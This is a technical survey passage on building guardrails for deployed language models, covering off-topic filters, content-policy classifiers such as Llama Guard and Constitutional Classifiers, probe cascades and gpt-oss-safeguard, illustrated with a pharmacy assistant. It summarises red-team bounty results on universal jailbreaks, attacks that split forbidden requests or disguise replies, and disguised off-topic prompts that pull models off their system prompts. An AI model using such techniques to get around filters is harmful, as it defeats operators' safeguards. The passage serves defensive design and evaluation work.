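To address the first two problems, Ansari and colleagues ask a language model whether each negative label is a proper noun, and then whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten class names most similar to it. These checks removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, about a quarter of the list.

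For the third, they join a class name to a negative label and test whether the combination fits better than the negative label alone. "Bee and tickseed sunflower" had a similarity of 0.344. Comparing this with 0.319 for the flower alone, again by softmax at a temperature of 0.01, gives

1 / [1 + exp(−(0.344 − 0.319) / 0.01)] ≈ 0.92

Adding the word "bee" should raise the similarity less if the picture contains no bee. In an OOD example, the best combination raised the similarity by only 0.016, which gives a value of about 0.83. The method takes the highest value over combinations of the five best class names and five best negative labels, and adds twice this maximum to NegLabel's share.

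Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, object to the selection step itself. No rule based on similarity is certain to separate related words from unrelated ones, so some related words always get through. They instead treat the vocabulary as a mixture, in which a fraction π of the words relate to some class and the rest do not. If V is the average softmax weight of all words and R the average for related words, the average for unrelated words is

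U = (V − πR) / (1 − π)

For example, if V is 10, R is 16 and π is 0.5, then U is 4. The score uses this corrected average, and nobody has to decide which individual words are unrelated.

The correction relies on two guesses. The true value of π is unknown, so Peng and colleagues set it to 0.5, though they report stable results over a wide range of values. They also have no list of related words, so they imitate one by adding random noise to the vectors of the class names. The noise is so small that the new vectors are nearly copies of the originals, and it seems doubtful that they represent related words such as "african daisy" or "costa rica".

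The table shows results with ImageNet as the reference, each averaged over four OOD sets. "OOD accepted" is the share of OOD pictures accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution pictures.

| Method | AUROC, older test sets | OOD accepted, older sets | AUROC, cleaner test sets | OOD accepted, cleaner sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOC | 0.818 | 85.2% | 0.752 | 80.2% |
| MCM | 0.908 | 43.9% | 0.860 | 52.6% |
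| CLIPN | 0.931 | 31.1% | 0.886 | 39.4% |
| NegLabel | 0.942 | 25.4% | 0.893 | 35.1% |
| Debiased negative mining | 0.945 | 22.4% | – | – |
| CSP | – | – | 0.900 | 34.5% |
| NegRefine | – | – | 0.918 | 30.1% |

The two sets of results are not comparable, because many pictures in the older sets are not OOD. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check in which 59.5% of sampled pictures from Places and 25.6% from Textures, both older sets, belonged to an ImageNet class. The benchmark penalises a detector for correctly accepting these pictures. This makes the three-point gain from debiased negative mining hard to interpret, and there is no direct comparison with NegRefine.

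Even NegRefine accepts 62% of the pictures in NINCO, the hardest of the cleaner sets. With only ten classes as the reference, it did slightly better than NegLabel on one test and slightly worse on another. Ten classes are easy to separate from other pictures, so NegRefine has fewer mistakes to correct.

### Off-topic filters built before launch

The closest equivalent for text is to turn the task description and the customer's message into vectors and measure their cosine similarity. The description usually exists already as the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a developer gives the model before any user's message. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) tried this in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, and it missed more than half of the off-topic messages. A system prompt and a question can be about the same subject and still be very different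 texts.

They instead trained a small classifier to judge whether a message fits a system prompt. They had no users yet, so they had GPT-4o write system prompts for many imaginary services, and on-topic and off-topic messages for each. They varied the subject, length and style, added random seed words for variety, and included awkward cases such as very short or multilingual messages. This produced more than two million pairs, of which they used about 17,000 for training and validation.

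The invented messages resemble the generated OOD examples that Abbas and colleagues used, but here the classifier also takes the task description as input. The same classifier can therefore work for a new assistant without retraining, as long as it can generalise to that assistant's system prompt.

Chua and colleagues tested a bi-encoder, which processes the system prompt and the message separately before combining them, and a cross-encoder, which processes them as one text. The table gives results on 17,201 other generated pairs. The false positive rates are calculated from the published figures, assuming that half the pairs are off-topic.

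| Filter | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | about 1% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95% | about 1% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked whether the message is off-topic | 99% | about 5% |
| GPT-4o, told in its own instructions to refuse off-topic messages | 97% | about 6% |
| Nearest neighbours, with three examples of each kind | 63% | about 4% |
| Cosine similarity | 42% | about 1% |

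The trained classifiers' main advantage over a language model is that they raise fewer false alarms. They are also fast, taking about 0.03 seconds per pair on an older graphics card. But GPT-4o wrote both the training and test messages, and real customers write differently. Results were similar on messages from other language models, though recall fell to 94% and 90% on those from Llama 3.1, and these messages were also synthetic. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used the filter internally since September 2024, but the paper does not report error rates from that use.

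*Fence* (2026) trains small language models on synthetic data matching a definition of the permitted topics. It repeatedly improves the prompt that generates the data, using a second model that classifies examples as generated or real. The trained models did better than a language model given simple prompts. However, the procedure starts from seed data, so it suits an operator with a few examples better than one with none.

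For the pharmacy, such a filter should flag the tax return. It is less clear how it would handle the Swahili question, because Chua and colleagues experimented mainly in English and the bi-encoder started from an English model. If a filter can't process the language of a message, it can't determine whether the message is about medicines, even if the description explicitly allows questions in every language.

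### Testing whether a model keeps to its task

The pharmacy could rely on the assistant's system prompt instead of a separate filter. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 specialised assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt stated the assistant's role, the requests it should handle, the requests it should refuse, and a reply to give when refusing, with examples.

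Each assistant received 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 off-topic exam questions in each of three languages. The researchers also had a language model reword every exam question to look like part of the assistant's job while keeping the same answer. The table gives English results for some of the models, none of them from 2026.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
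|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 73% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 100% | 70% | 4% |

Across the 12 open-weight models in the main comparison, the disguise reduced the average refusal rate from 70% to 26%. The introduction gives 70.72% as the failure rate of three prominent models on disguised questions, but that figure is the increase in failures, and the failure rate is about 83% according to the tables.

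Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were not consistently better. With 30 billion parameters, the reasoning version refused 93% of disguised questions, compared with 24% without reasoning, but with 32 billion the rate fell from 17% to 4%. The models in the table have newer successors. The two best results suggest that a model can keep to its task, but they do not show that an arbitrary rented model will.

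Lei and colleagues then tried adding a line after each message. One version was a reminder to return to the system prompt, and the other was an instruction to restate the request in its simplest form before answering. The reminder raised Llama 3.3's refusal of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refusal rose from 37% to 94%, but acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 97% to 57%. In Hindi, the reminder reduced Mistral's acceptance of legitimate questions from 67% to 19%. An operator would therefore need to test such a line with legitimate questions in every language customers use.

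One mistake can also affect the rest of a conversation. After Llama 3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, answered one disguised off-topic question, it refused only 53% of plain off-topic questions, down from nearly 100%. A separate filter that judges each message alone would avoid this problem, but it would lack the context needed to understand some messages.

These tests probably make the task look easier than it is with ordinary customers' messages. Three people checked every legitimate question, and the researchers kept only those that all three considered on-topic. The plain off-topic questions were multiple-choice exam questions, which differ from customers' messages in form as well as subject. Both groups lack borderline requests, where a description is most likely to be unclear.

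### Written limits on operating conditions

*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that, under European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidelines, developers define an "operational design domain" for the machine-learning part of a system. This domain sets out the intended operating conditions and guides data management.

Consider a camera system that recognises runways. Its domain might require a height of 50 to 300 metres, visibility of at least 5 kilometres and daylight. An altimeter, a visibility sensor and a clock can check these limits directly, without any model of what runway pictures look like. If cⱼ is the measured value of condition j, and lⱼ and uⱼ are its limits, the rule is

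flag x if cⱼ < lⱼ or cⱼ > uⱼ for any j

Such a rule is easy to explain and audit, but it can exclude many ordinary inputs. If each of ten independent conditions excludes 5% of ordinary inputs, together they exclude 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The rule can also miss dangerous combinations. Low sun and a wet runway may each be within limits, but together they may produce glare unlike anything in the tests.

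EASA is still developing its rules. It published proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to the separate branches of aviation, as Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports. In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". That requirement concerns the system as a whole, but an operator can also check every input against the limits of that domain.

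It is less clear how to choose the limits. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA offers limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its machine-learning part, and identifies defining the domain as a central difficulty.

The pharmacy could write similar limits for its assistant. It might accept only messages of up to 2,000 characters, without attachments, in languages for which a pharmacist has checked the answers. If nobody has checked the Swahili answers, the Swahili question goes to a person, and the pharmacy knows why. Short English messages about tax returns and forged prescriptions meet these conditions, so the pharmacy would still need to describe the subjects the assistant should handle.

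### What a description leaves out

Suppose the pharmacy writes, "This assistant answers customers' questions about medicines." That description omits opening hours, complaints and lost parcels. It also seems to exclude a request like "Please send me a list of this year's prescriptions for my tax return", which the pharmacy may well want to help with even though it is partly about tax. Counter staff could list such requests before launch, but they will miss some.

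A broader description, such as "This assistant helps customers with anything they need", has the opposite problem because it would even allow the assistant to fill in the tax return. Chua and colleagues similarly note that "off-topic" has little meaning when a system prompt is very open. A list of permitted tasks, such as explaining doses, giving opening hours and supplying prescription records, is more useful than either description because it covers supplying the record but not giving tax advice.

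Messages that combine topics are a problem even when the description is good. A customer might ask how long to wait between doses of paracetamol and also how to claim medical costs against tax. A single verdict on the whole message either blocks the dosage question or lets the tax question through. The bee on the flower posed the same problem for NegLabel, but combining labels only helps to recognise that something acceptable is present, not to remove the unacceptable part.

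The pharmacy could split the message into separate requests and judge each one, answering the first and declining the second. But later requests often depend on earlier ones. For example, "And for a child?" is on-topic after a question about paracetamol but has no clear topic alone. The filter would therefore also need the preceding messages, and Chua and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

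The forged prescription is harder to flag because it is on-topic for a pharmacy. Chua and colleagues report that their bi-encoder flagged 99% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and between 86% and 97% in two others. But they paired each request with a randomly chosen system prompt, so nearly all of the requests must have been off-topic as well as harmful. A request for help with a weapon is easy to flag when the assistant's job is to summarise legal documents. The tests do not measure how well the filter flags harmful requests that are on-topic, such as one from a forger writing to a pharmacy.

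A description that covers purpose would help, for example one that limits the assistant to helping customers use medicines prescribed for them. The pharmacy could also explicitly forbid forgery, which would add a content policy to the task description. Neither addition helps when a patient and a forger send the same message.

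## Writing a content policy and training a classifier on it

The request for a forged prescription is fluent, familiar to the model and, if the job is described loosely, on-topic for a pharmacy. To catch it reliably, a filter needs a written policy as its reference. The score then estimates how likely a message is to break one of the policy's rules. Whether the message is unusual no longer matters, since requests for forgeries would still be forbidden if half of all customers made them.

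Training a classifier on a written content policy does not require the developer's training data, but someone has to write the policy and turn it into examples the classifier can learn from.

### The parts of a rule

The rule "No illegal requests" is too vague to use. For example, it doesn't make clear whether customers can ask if it is legal to take codeine abroad, when they are asking about a crime in order to avoid committing it. A rule needs a definition, examples of messages that break it, similar messages that don't, and any exceptions. The pharmacy's rule on forgery might look like this.

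| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Definition | The assistant must not help anyone create, alter or use a prescription that no authorised prescriber issued in that form. |
| Violating examples | "Change the 14 tablets on this scan to 44." "Write me a prescription for sleeping pills in my doctor's name." |
| Permitted near-misses | "My prescription says 14 tablets, but my doctor told me 28. Who can correct it?" "I lost my prescription. How do I get another?" "Someone used my name on a fake prescription. Whom do I tell?" |
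| Exception | Staff who have logged in may ask for invented forgeries to train colleagues. |
| Unclear cases | If a message has an obvious innocent reading, it passes. If the person labelling it cannot decide, a pharmacist does. |

The definition depends on what the help would achieve, not on the subject. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot safety benchmark, makes the same distinction. A reply may describe a crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it.

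The near-misses share most of their vocabulary with the violations. Without the near-misses, a classifier could do well on its training examples by flagging any message that mentions a prescription and a number of tablets. The exception depends on whether the sender has logged in, and the message does not contain that information. Either the classifier receives it along with the text, or other software applies the exception afterwards.

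The pharmacy does not have to copy every exception from a general policy. Ghosh and colleagues allow characters in a story to encourage crimes, which makes sense for a chatbot that writes fiction, but the pharmacy's assistant has no reason to write stories.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A policy can list what is forbidden and allow the rest, or list what is permitted and block the rest. The choice matters for messages that the policy's writers did not foresee. Suppose 200 of the pharmacy's next 10,000 messages are of unforeseen kinds, and four of those are harmful. A policy that lists what is forbidden lets all four through, while one that lists what is permitted blocks them along with the 196 harmless ones.

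A general chatbot has too many legitimate uses for anyone to list, so its developer has little choice but to list what is forbidden. The pharmacy can come much closer to a complete list of permitted tasks, and it has staff who can answer the messages that the list leaves out. Since the forger's request is on-topic, the pharmacy needs a forbidden list as well, and it could combine the two with this rule:

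flag x if x matches a forbidden rule, or if x matches no permitted rule

The forbidden list takes priority, so the forgery is flagged even though it also matches a permitted entry. The tax return is flagged because it matches neither list.

### Fixed taxonomies

Many operators start from a ready-made list of harms. An early example is Meta's guard model, *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which covers six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The team took opening messages from a public dataset, generated replies with a Llama model, and had in-house testers label 13,997 messages and replies. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three-quarters of these. The first token of the model's output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" is the score.

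Each input includes the category descriptions, so an operator can leave some out. To make the model respond to such changes, Inan and colleagues removed categories at random during training. If they removed every category that an example violated, they relabelled the example "safe".

They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that ought to be flagged. On Llama Guard's own test messages, it scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, at 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847. Each did better on messages labelled under its own policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger version of this problem in image guard models. Models fine-tuned on one policy failed on others, and some lost their basic ability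 to follow instructions.

Later versions of Llama Guard use categories from MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks and published AILuminate. Its taxonomy has 12 categories in three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
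- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice. These may be harmless in some products, so an operator can switch them off.

The model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a 2025 guard model for text and images, lists 14 categories, including one for elections and one for misuse of tools that run code. Its definition of specialised advice is awkward for a pharmacy because it covers any reply containing "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice". The table shows the verdicts that the definitions imply when read literally.

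| Message | What the pharmacy wants | Specialised advice on | Specialised advice off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage question, English or Swahili | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Tax return | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Forged prescription | Flag | Flag, as a non-violent crime | Flag, as a non-violent crime |

Neither setting does what the pharmacy wants. Switching the category off also removes protection against replies that describe dangerous activities as safe, because Meta puts those replies in the same category.

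The MLCommons version allows medical advice if the reply includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators not to check whether the advice is accurate. A reply that recommends ten times the safe dose and ends with a disclaimer would therefore pass. The pharmacy can use a ready-made taxonomy for general crimes, but it needs its own rules about medicines.

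### From a written policy to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to train a classifier when there are few real examples of violations. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses a "constitution", a policy that lists harmful and harmless content. The main automated tests used a constitution about chemical weapons.

1. **Write both sides.** The harmful list covers acquiring, making and using certain chemical weapons. The harmless list has three parts: ordinary chemistry, such as the uses of common medicines; ordinary requests on other subjects; and harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry.

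2. **Generate examples.** A language model without training to refuse writes messages for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any refusals that slip in.

3. **Vary them.** Software translates and paraphrases the examples, changes the system prompt, and adds known techniques for getting around safeguards. The label stays the same.

4. **Train.** One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's output. The training data also include a pool of harmless conversations from contractors. The output classifier updates its score at every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

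5. **Set the thresholds.** Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits. On WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, the system could block at most 0.5 percentage points more multi-turn conversations than an unprotected model, and at most 5% of single-turn ones. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless messages that look harmful, it could block at most five points more.

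In step 4, classifiers did best when they started from a model without post-training. Sharma and colleagues think this is because post-training gives a model a general idea of harm that can conflict with the constitution. For example, a model may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, even though this constitution covers only chemical weapons.

The trained system blocked 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused 19 more of 5,000 real conversations (0.38%) and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. An earlier prototype, with a different constitution, had refused about 44% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals partly to a much longer harmless list.

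They tested the value of that list by training classifiers without the examples generated from it. Including the examples improved detection by more than 40%. Harmless examples help to catch harmful messages because of the limit on false alarms. If harmless chemistry questions get high scores, the threshold has to rise to let them pass, and more harmful messages then fall below it.

The pharmacy could follow the same steps on a small scale. It could expand its three near-misses and two violations into several hundred messages that vary in medicine, wording and politeness, and have a pharmacist check a sample of the labels. Old messages that staff were glad to answer could serve as the harmless pool. The generated forgeries may still be more explicit than real ones.

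### Judging the reply together with the request

Separate input and output classifiers can miss a violation that is visible only when the message and reply are read together. Attackers have split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts, or had the model disguise its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaces both classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the user's message and then keeps checking the reply in the context of that message as the model writes.

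This also helps with ambiguous messages, such as the request to fill in a prescription form. The exchange is harmless if the assistant explains that a doctor has to fill in the form, and forbidden if the assistant writes a prescription.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheaper first stage. The first stage reads everything, and the costlier classifier reads only what the first stage finds suspicious. The average cost per exchange is

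C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second stages and e is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. In an intermediate version, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, C is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, so the cascade costs less than half as much as running the second stage on everything.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses activations the guarded model has already computed. For each token t, it multiplies the activations from all layers, ψₜ, by a set of learned weights W and adds a constant b:

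zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b

A higher z means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Computing z takes about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The first stage therefore uses almost no compute by comparison, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so C is about 0.055 × c₂.

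Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless sentences, after which only one turns to a forbidden subject. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards the middle, since half its labels are "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues first average the score over 16 tokens, which stops a single odd token from triggering a flag. They then weight each position's contribution to the training error by

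wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. If z̄ is −4 during the opening and 2 at the forbidden part, a position in the forbidden part counts about 400 times as much as one in the opening. The probe can then give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. In harmless conversations, the same weighting heavily penalises any position with a high score.

For an escalated exchange, the system combines both scores:

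z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's score is 1 and the classifier's is −2, the combined score is −0.35, so the second stage can overrule the first. The combination worked better than either part alone. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe and classifier make different mistakes. But exchanges that the probe fails to escalate never reach the second stage. If the probe escalates 98% of forbidden exchanges and the second stage flags 95% of those, recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.

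The pharmacy cannot add such a probe to its rented model because it has no access to the activations. It could train one on a small open model that reads the same messages, but it would then have to pay to run that model on every message.

### How far the 2026 results go

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems trained to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a field. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

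| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

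The advertised 40-fold saving in compute compares the last system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with separate classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold. Some of the saving comes from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software, which alone cut the exchange classifier's compute to about a third. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute.

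The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls it the rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that were refused, rightly or wrongly. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, the average false positive rate cannot be much higher than 0.05%, though it could be much higher for some groups of users, such as chemists. The figure doesn't measure recall, because nobody counted the forbidden queries that got through.

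Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% reduction from the first generation's 0.38%, but the earlier figure came from a different policy and sample of traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused 0.073%. Against that baseline, the reduction was about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

Adversarial testing of the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weak evidence that it is harder to break than its predecessors. At the rate testers found vulnerabilities in the two-stage system without a probe, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at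 the rate for separate classifiers, that chance would be about 12%. These figures are calculated as if queries were independent, which they are not, and the questions and rewards also changed between rounds of testing.

The testers do not represent all possible attackers either. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe. The tests did not cover forged documents, off-task requests or most other things an ordinary business might forbid.

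### Harms that no rule names

The chemical-weapons constitution lists "creating a fake ID" and "creating counterfeit money" as harmless, to train the classifier to flag only chemical-weapons content. A classifier trained on it should therefore not block the pharmacy's forger. An operator who relies on a provider's classifiers needs to know which harms they cover.

A catch-all rule can widen a policy's coverage. In Llama Guard's original taxonomy, the criminal planning category included crimes that fit no other category. But a catch-all rule does not supply examples of harms its writers haven't thought of, and people label messages less consistently when the rule is vaguer.

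The other remedy is to update the policy. Sharma and colleagues' method makes this fairly quick, because the operator can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain. But someone has to notice the new harm first, and the pharmacy would have to read some accepted messages as well as flagged ones to find abuse that the filter missed. If one accepted message in 5,000 is a new kind of abuse, a random sample of 500 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Complaints and reports from counter staff may reveal the problem sooner.

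### Wording that annotators read differently

A classifier cannot learn a consistent rule from inconsistent labels. Suppose two pharmacists label the same 1,000 messages under the forgery rule. Each flags 50, but only 25 of these are the same messages. They agree on 950 of the 1,000, or 95%, which sounds good. But two people who each flagged 5% of messages at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

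κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A classifier that copied the first pharmacist perfectly would have a recall of 50% against the second pharmacist's labels. More training on the first pharmacist's labels would not improve that figure.

Annotators sometimes disagree because they apply their own standards instead of the written ones. The choice of standard can change many labels. In a test set by Piao and colleagues, the same images are labelled under five policies, and the share labelled unsafe ranges from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. Ghosh and colleagues therefore instruct annotators to judge only by the policy and not by their personal views, to treat truly ambiguous content as harmless, and to send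 cases they cannot decide for further review.

The pharmacy could have two people label a few hundred messages before it generates any training data, and use each disagreement to clarify a definition or add a near-miss. Majority voting is another common way to resolve disagreements. In ToxicChat, one of the public test sets that Inan and colleagues used, a message counts as toxic only if at least three annotators agree. Voting gives each message a single label, but that label doesn't show how divided the annotators were.

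Better wording cannot settle every case. Two pharmacists may understand the rule the same way and still disagree about whether a person asking for help with a prescription form is a forger, because the message does not contain the answer. In such cases, the policy can only specify which mistake the pharmacy would rather make.

### Over-blocking

Over-blocking often happens when a harmless message resembles a forbidden one. XSTest, a 2023 test set by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe questions of this kind, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench, from 2024, extended the idea to about 80,000 messages written by language models. Both are useful for finding classifiers that react to single words. But the questions are deliberately difficult, so the share of safe questions a filter blocks does not show how often it will block harmless messages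 from real users.

The 2025 results from Sharma and colleagues show how much the rate depends on who is asking. The figures below are all for the same chemical-weapons classifiers.

| Harmless inputs | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| General conversations with Claude | 0.38% more than without classifiers |
| Users' questions related to chemistry | 3.4% more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions | 1.50% |
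| Chemistry questions in GPQA, which are at graduate level | 26.05% |

The 2026 systems refuse much less ordinary traffic, between 0.036% and 0.073%. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so an average over general traffic is a poor guide to the refusal rate on a specialised service.

Nearly every message to the pharmacy is about medicines, and many mention prescriptions, so its situation is more like that of the chemistry users. If it receives 1,000 messages a day, a rate of 0.38% would wrongly block about four of them, and a rate of 3.4% would wrongly block 34.

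The most direct remedy is to add each wrongly blocked topic to the permitted near-misses and retrain, which reduced false positives in Sharma and colleagues' preliminary experiments. Larger classifiers also blocked fewer of the difficult chemistry questions at the same rate of detection, which suggests that some errors come from limited understanding of the subject. But an operator learns about a wrongly blocked message only if someone reviews it or the customer complains, and many customers will go elsewhere instead. Adding near-misses can also make the classifier accept real violations with similar wording, so the pharmacy has to remeasure recall after each change.

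### Languages the classifier handles badly

A policy can apply in every language while the classifier trained on it works well in only a few. All the fine-tuning data for the original Llama Guard was in English, and Inan and colleagues do not guarantee adequate performance in other languages. According to its model card, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* covers eight languages, which Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* lists as English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Llama Guard 4 supports text in the same languages, so neither model officially covers Swahili. The first version of AILuminate tests chatbots only in English, with French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese planned, so it would not reveal a weakness in Swahili either.

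A classifier that reads Swahili badly may miss a request for a forgery or wrongly flag the paracetamol question. Sharma and colleagues include classifier instructions to flag any completely unintelligible conversation, which is reasonable when the danger is a coded discussion of chemical weapons. If the pharmacy copied the instruction, it could block customers whose language the classifier does not know.

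Sharma and colleagues translate some of their generated examples into other languages for training, and the pharmacy could do the same. Translation works best for clear violations, because the difference between a forgery and a permitted near-miss can depend on a few words. A poor translation may lose that difference and leave the example with the wrong label.

Alternatively, the pharmacy could translate each message into English before classifying it. This needs no new training, but translation errors will cause filtering errors. If the translation turns "dawa", the ordinary Swahili word for medicine, into "drugs", a question about a dose may look like one about narcotics.

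With either remedy, the pharmacy needs test messages written by Swahili speakers, including many forbidden ones. If the filter catches all of 20 forbidden messages, its true recall could be as low as 86%, because a filter with that recall has about a 5% chance of catching all 20. To rule out a recall below 95% with the same confidence, the pharmacy would need to test 59 forbidden messages and see the filter catch all 59.

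## Having a model read the policy for each input

Whenever the pharmacy changes a rule, it has to retrain any classifier that learned the old one. A run-time policy guard avoids this. It is a language model that receives the policy text with each message and labels the message according to whether it breaks a rule. To change a rule, the pharmacy edits the text, and the change applies from the next message.

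Suppose the pharmacy's policy forbids anything to do with tax, but customers keep asking for lists of their prescriptions to attach to their tax returns. The pharmacy adds the sentence "Customers may ask for records of their own prescriptions for any purpose." A guard that follows the text will now allow these requests and still flag requests for tax advice. Tests of whether guards follow the text that closely have had mixed results.

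### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a run-time policy guard in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters. Anyone can download the weights, so the pharmacy could run the smaller model itself. The operator puts the policy in the system message and the text to judge in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a label in the format the policy specifies, such as 0 or 1, or the number of the broken rule.

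OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts having a model read the policy for each input with using an ordinary classifier, which is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. OpenAI reports that reasoning helps such models apply newly written policies.

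OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends writing a policy with much the same parts as the pharmacy's rule on forgery, plus instructions on how to answer. It advises against words like "usually" and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model gives reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Putting several policies in one prompt reduces accuracy somewhat. The pharmacy's forbidden rules, near-misses and permitted tasks could easily exceed 600 tokens, so the pharmacy may have to split them over several calls.

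### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) has results from one internal test and two public ones. In the internal test, the model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The public tests report F1, which combines precision and recall:

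F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard with a precision of 90% and a recall of 60% has an F1 of 72%.

| Model | Right under all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
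| gpt-oss-120b, before guard training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before guard training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

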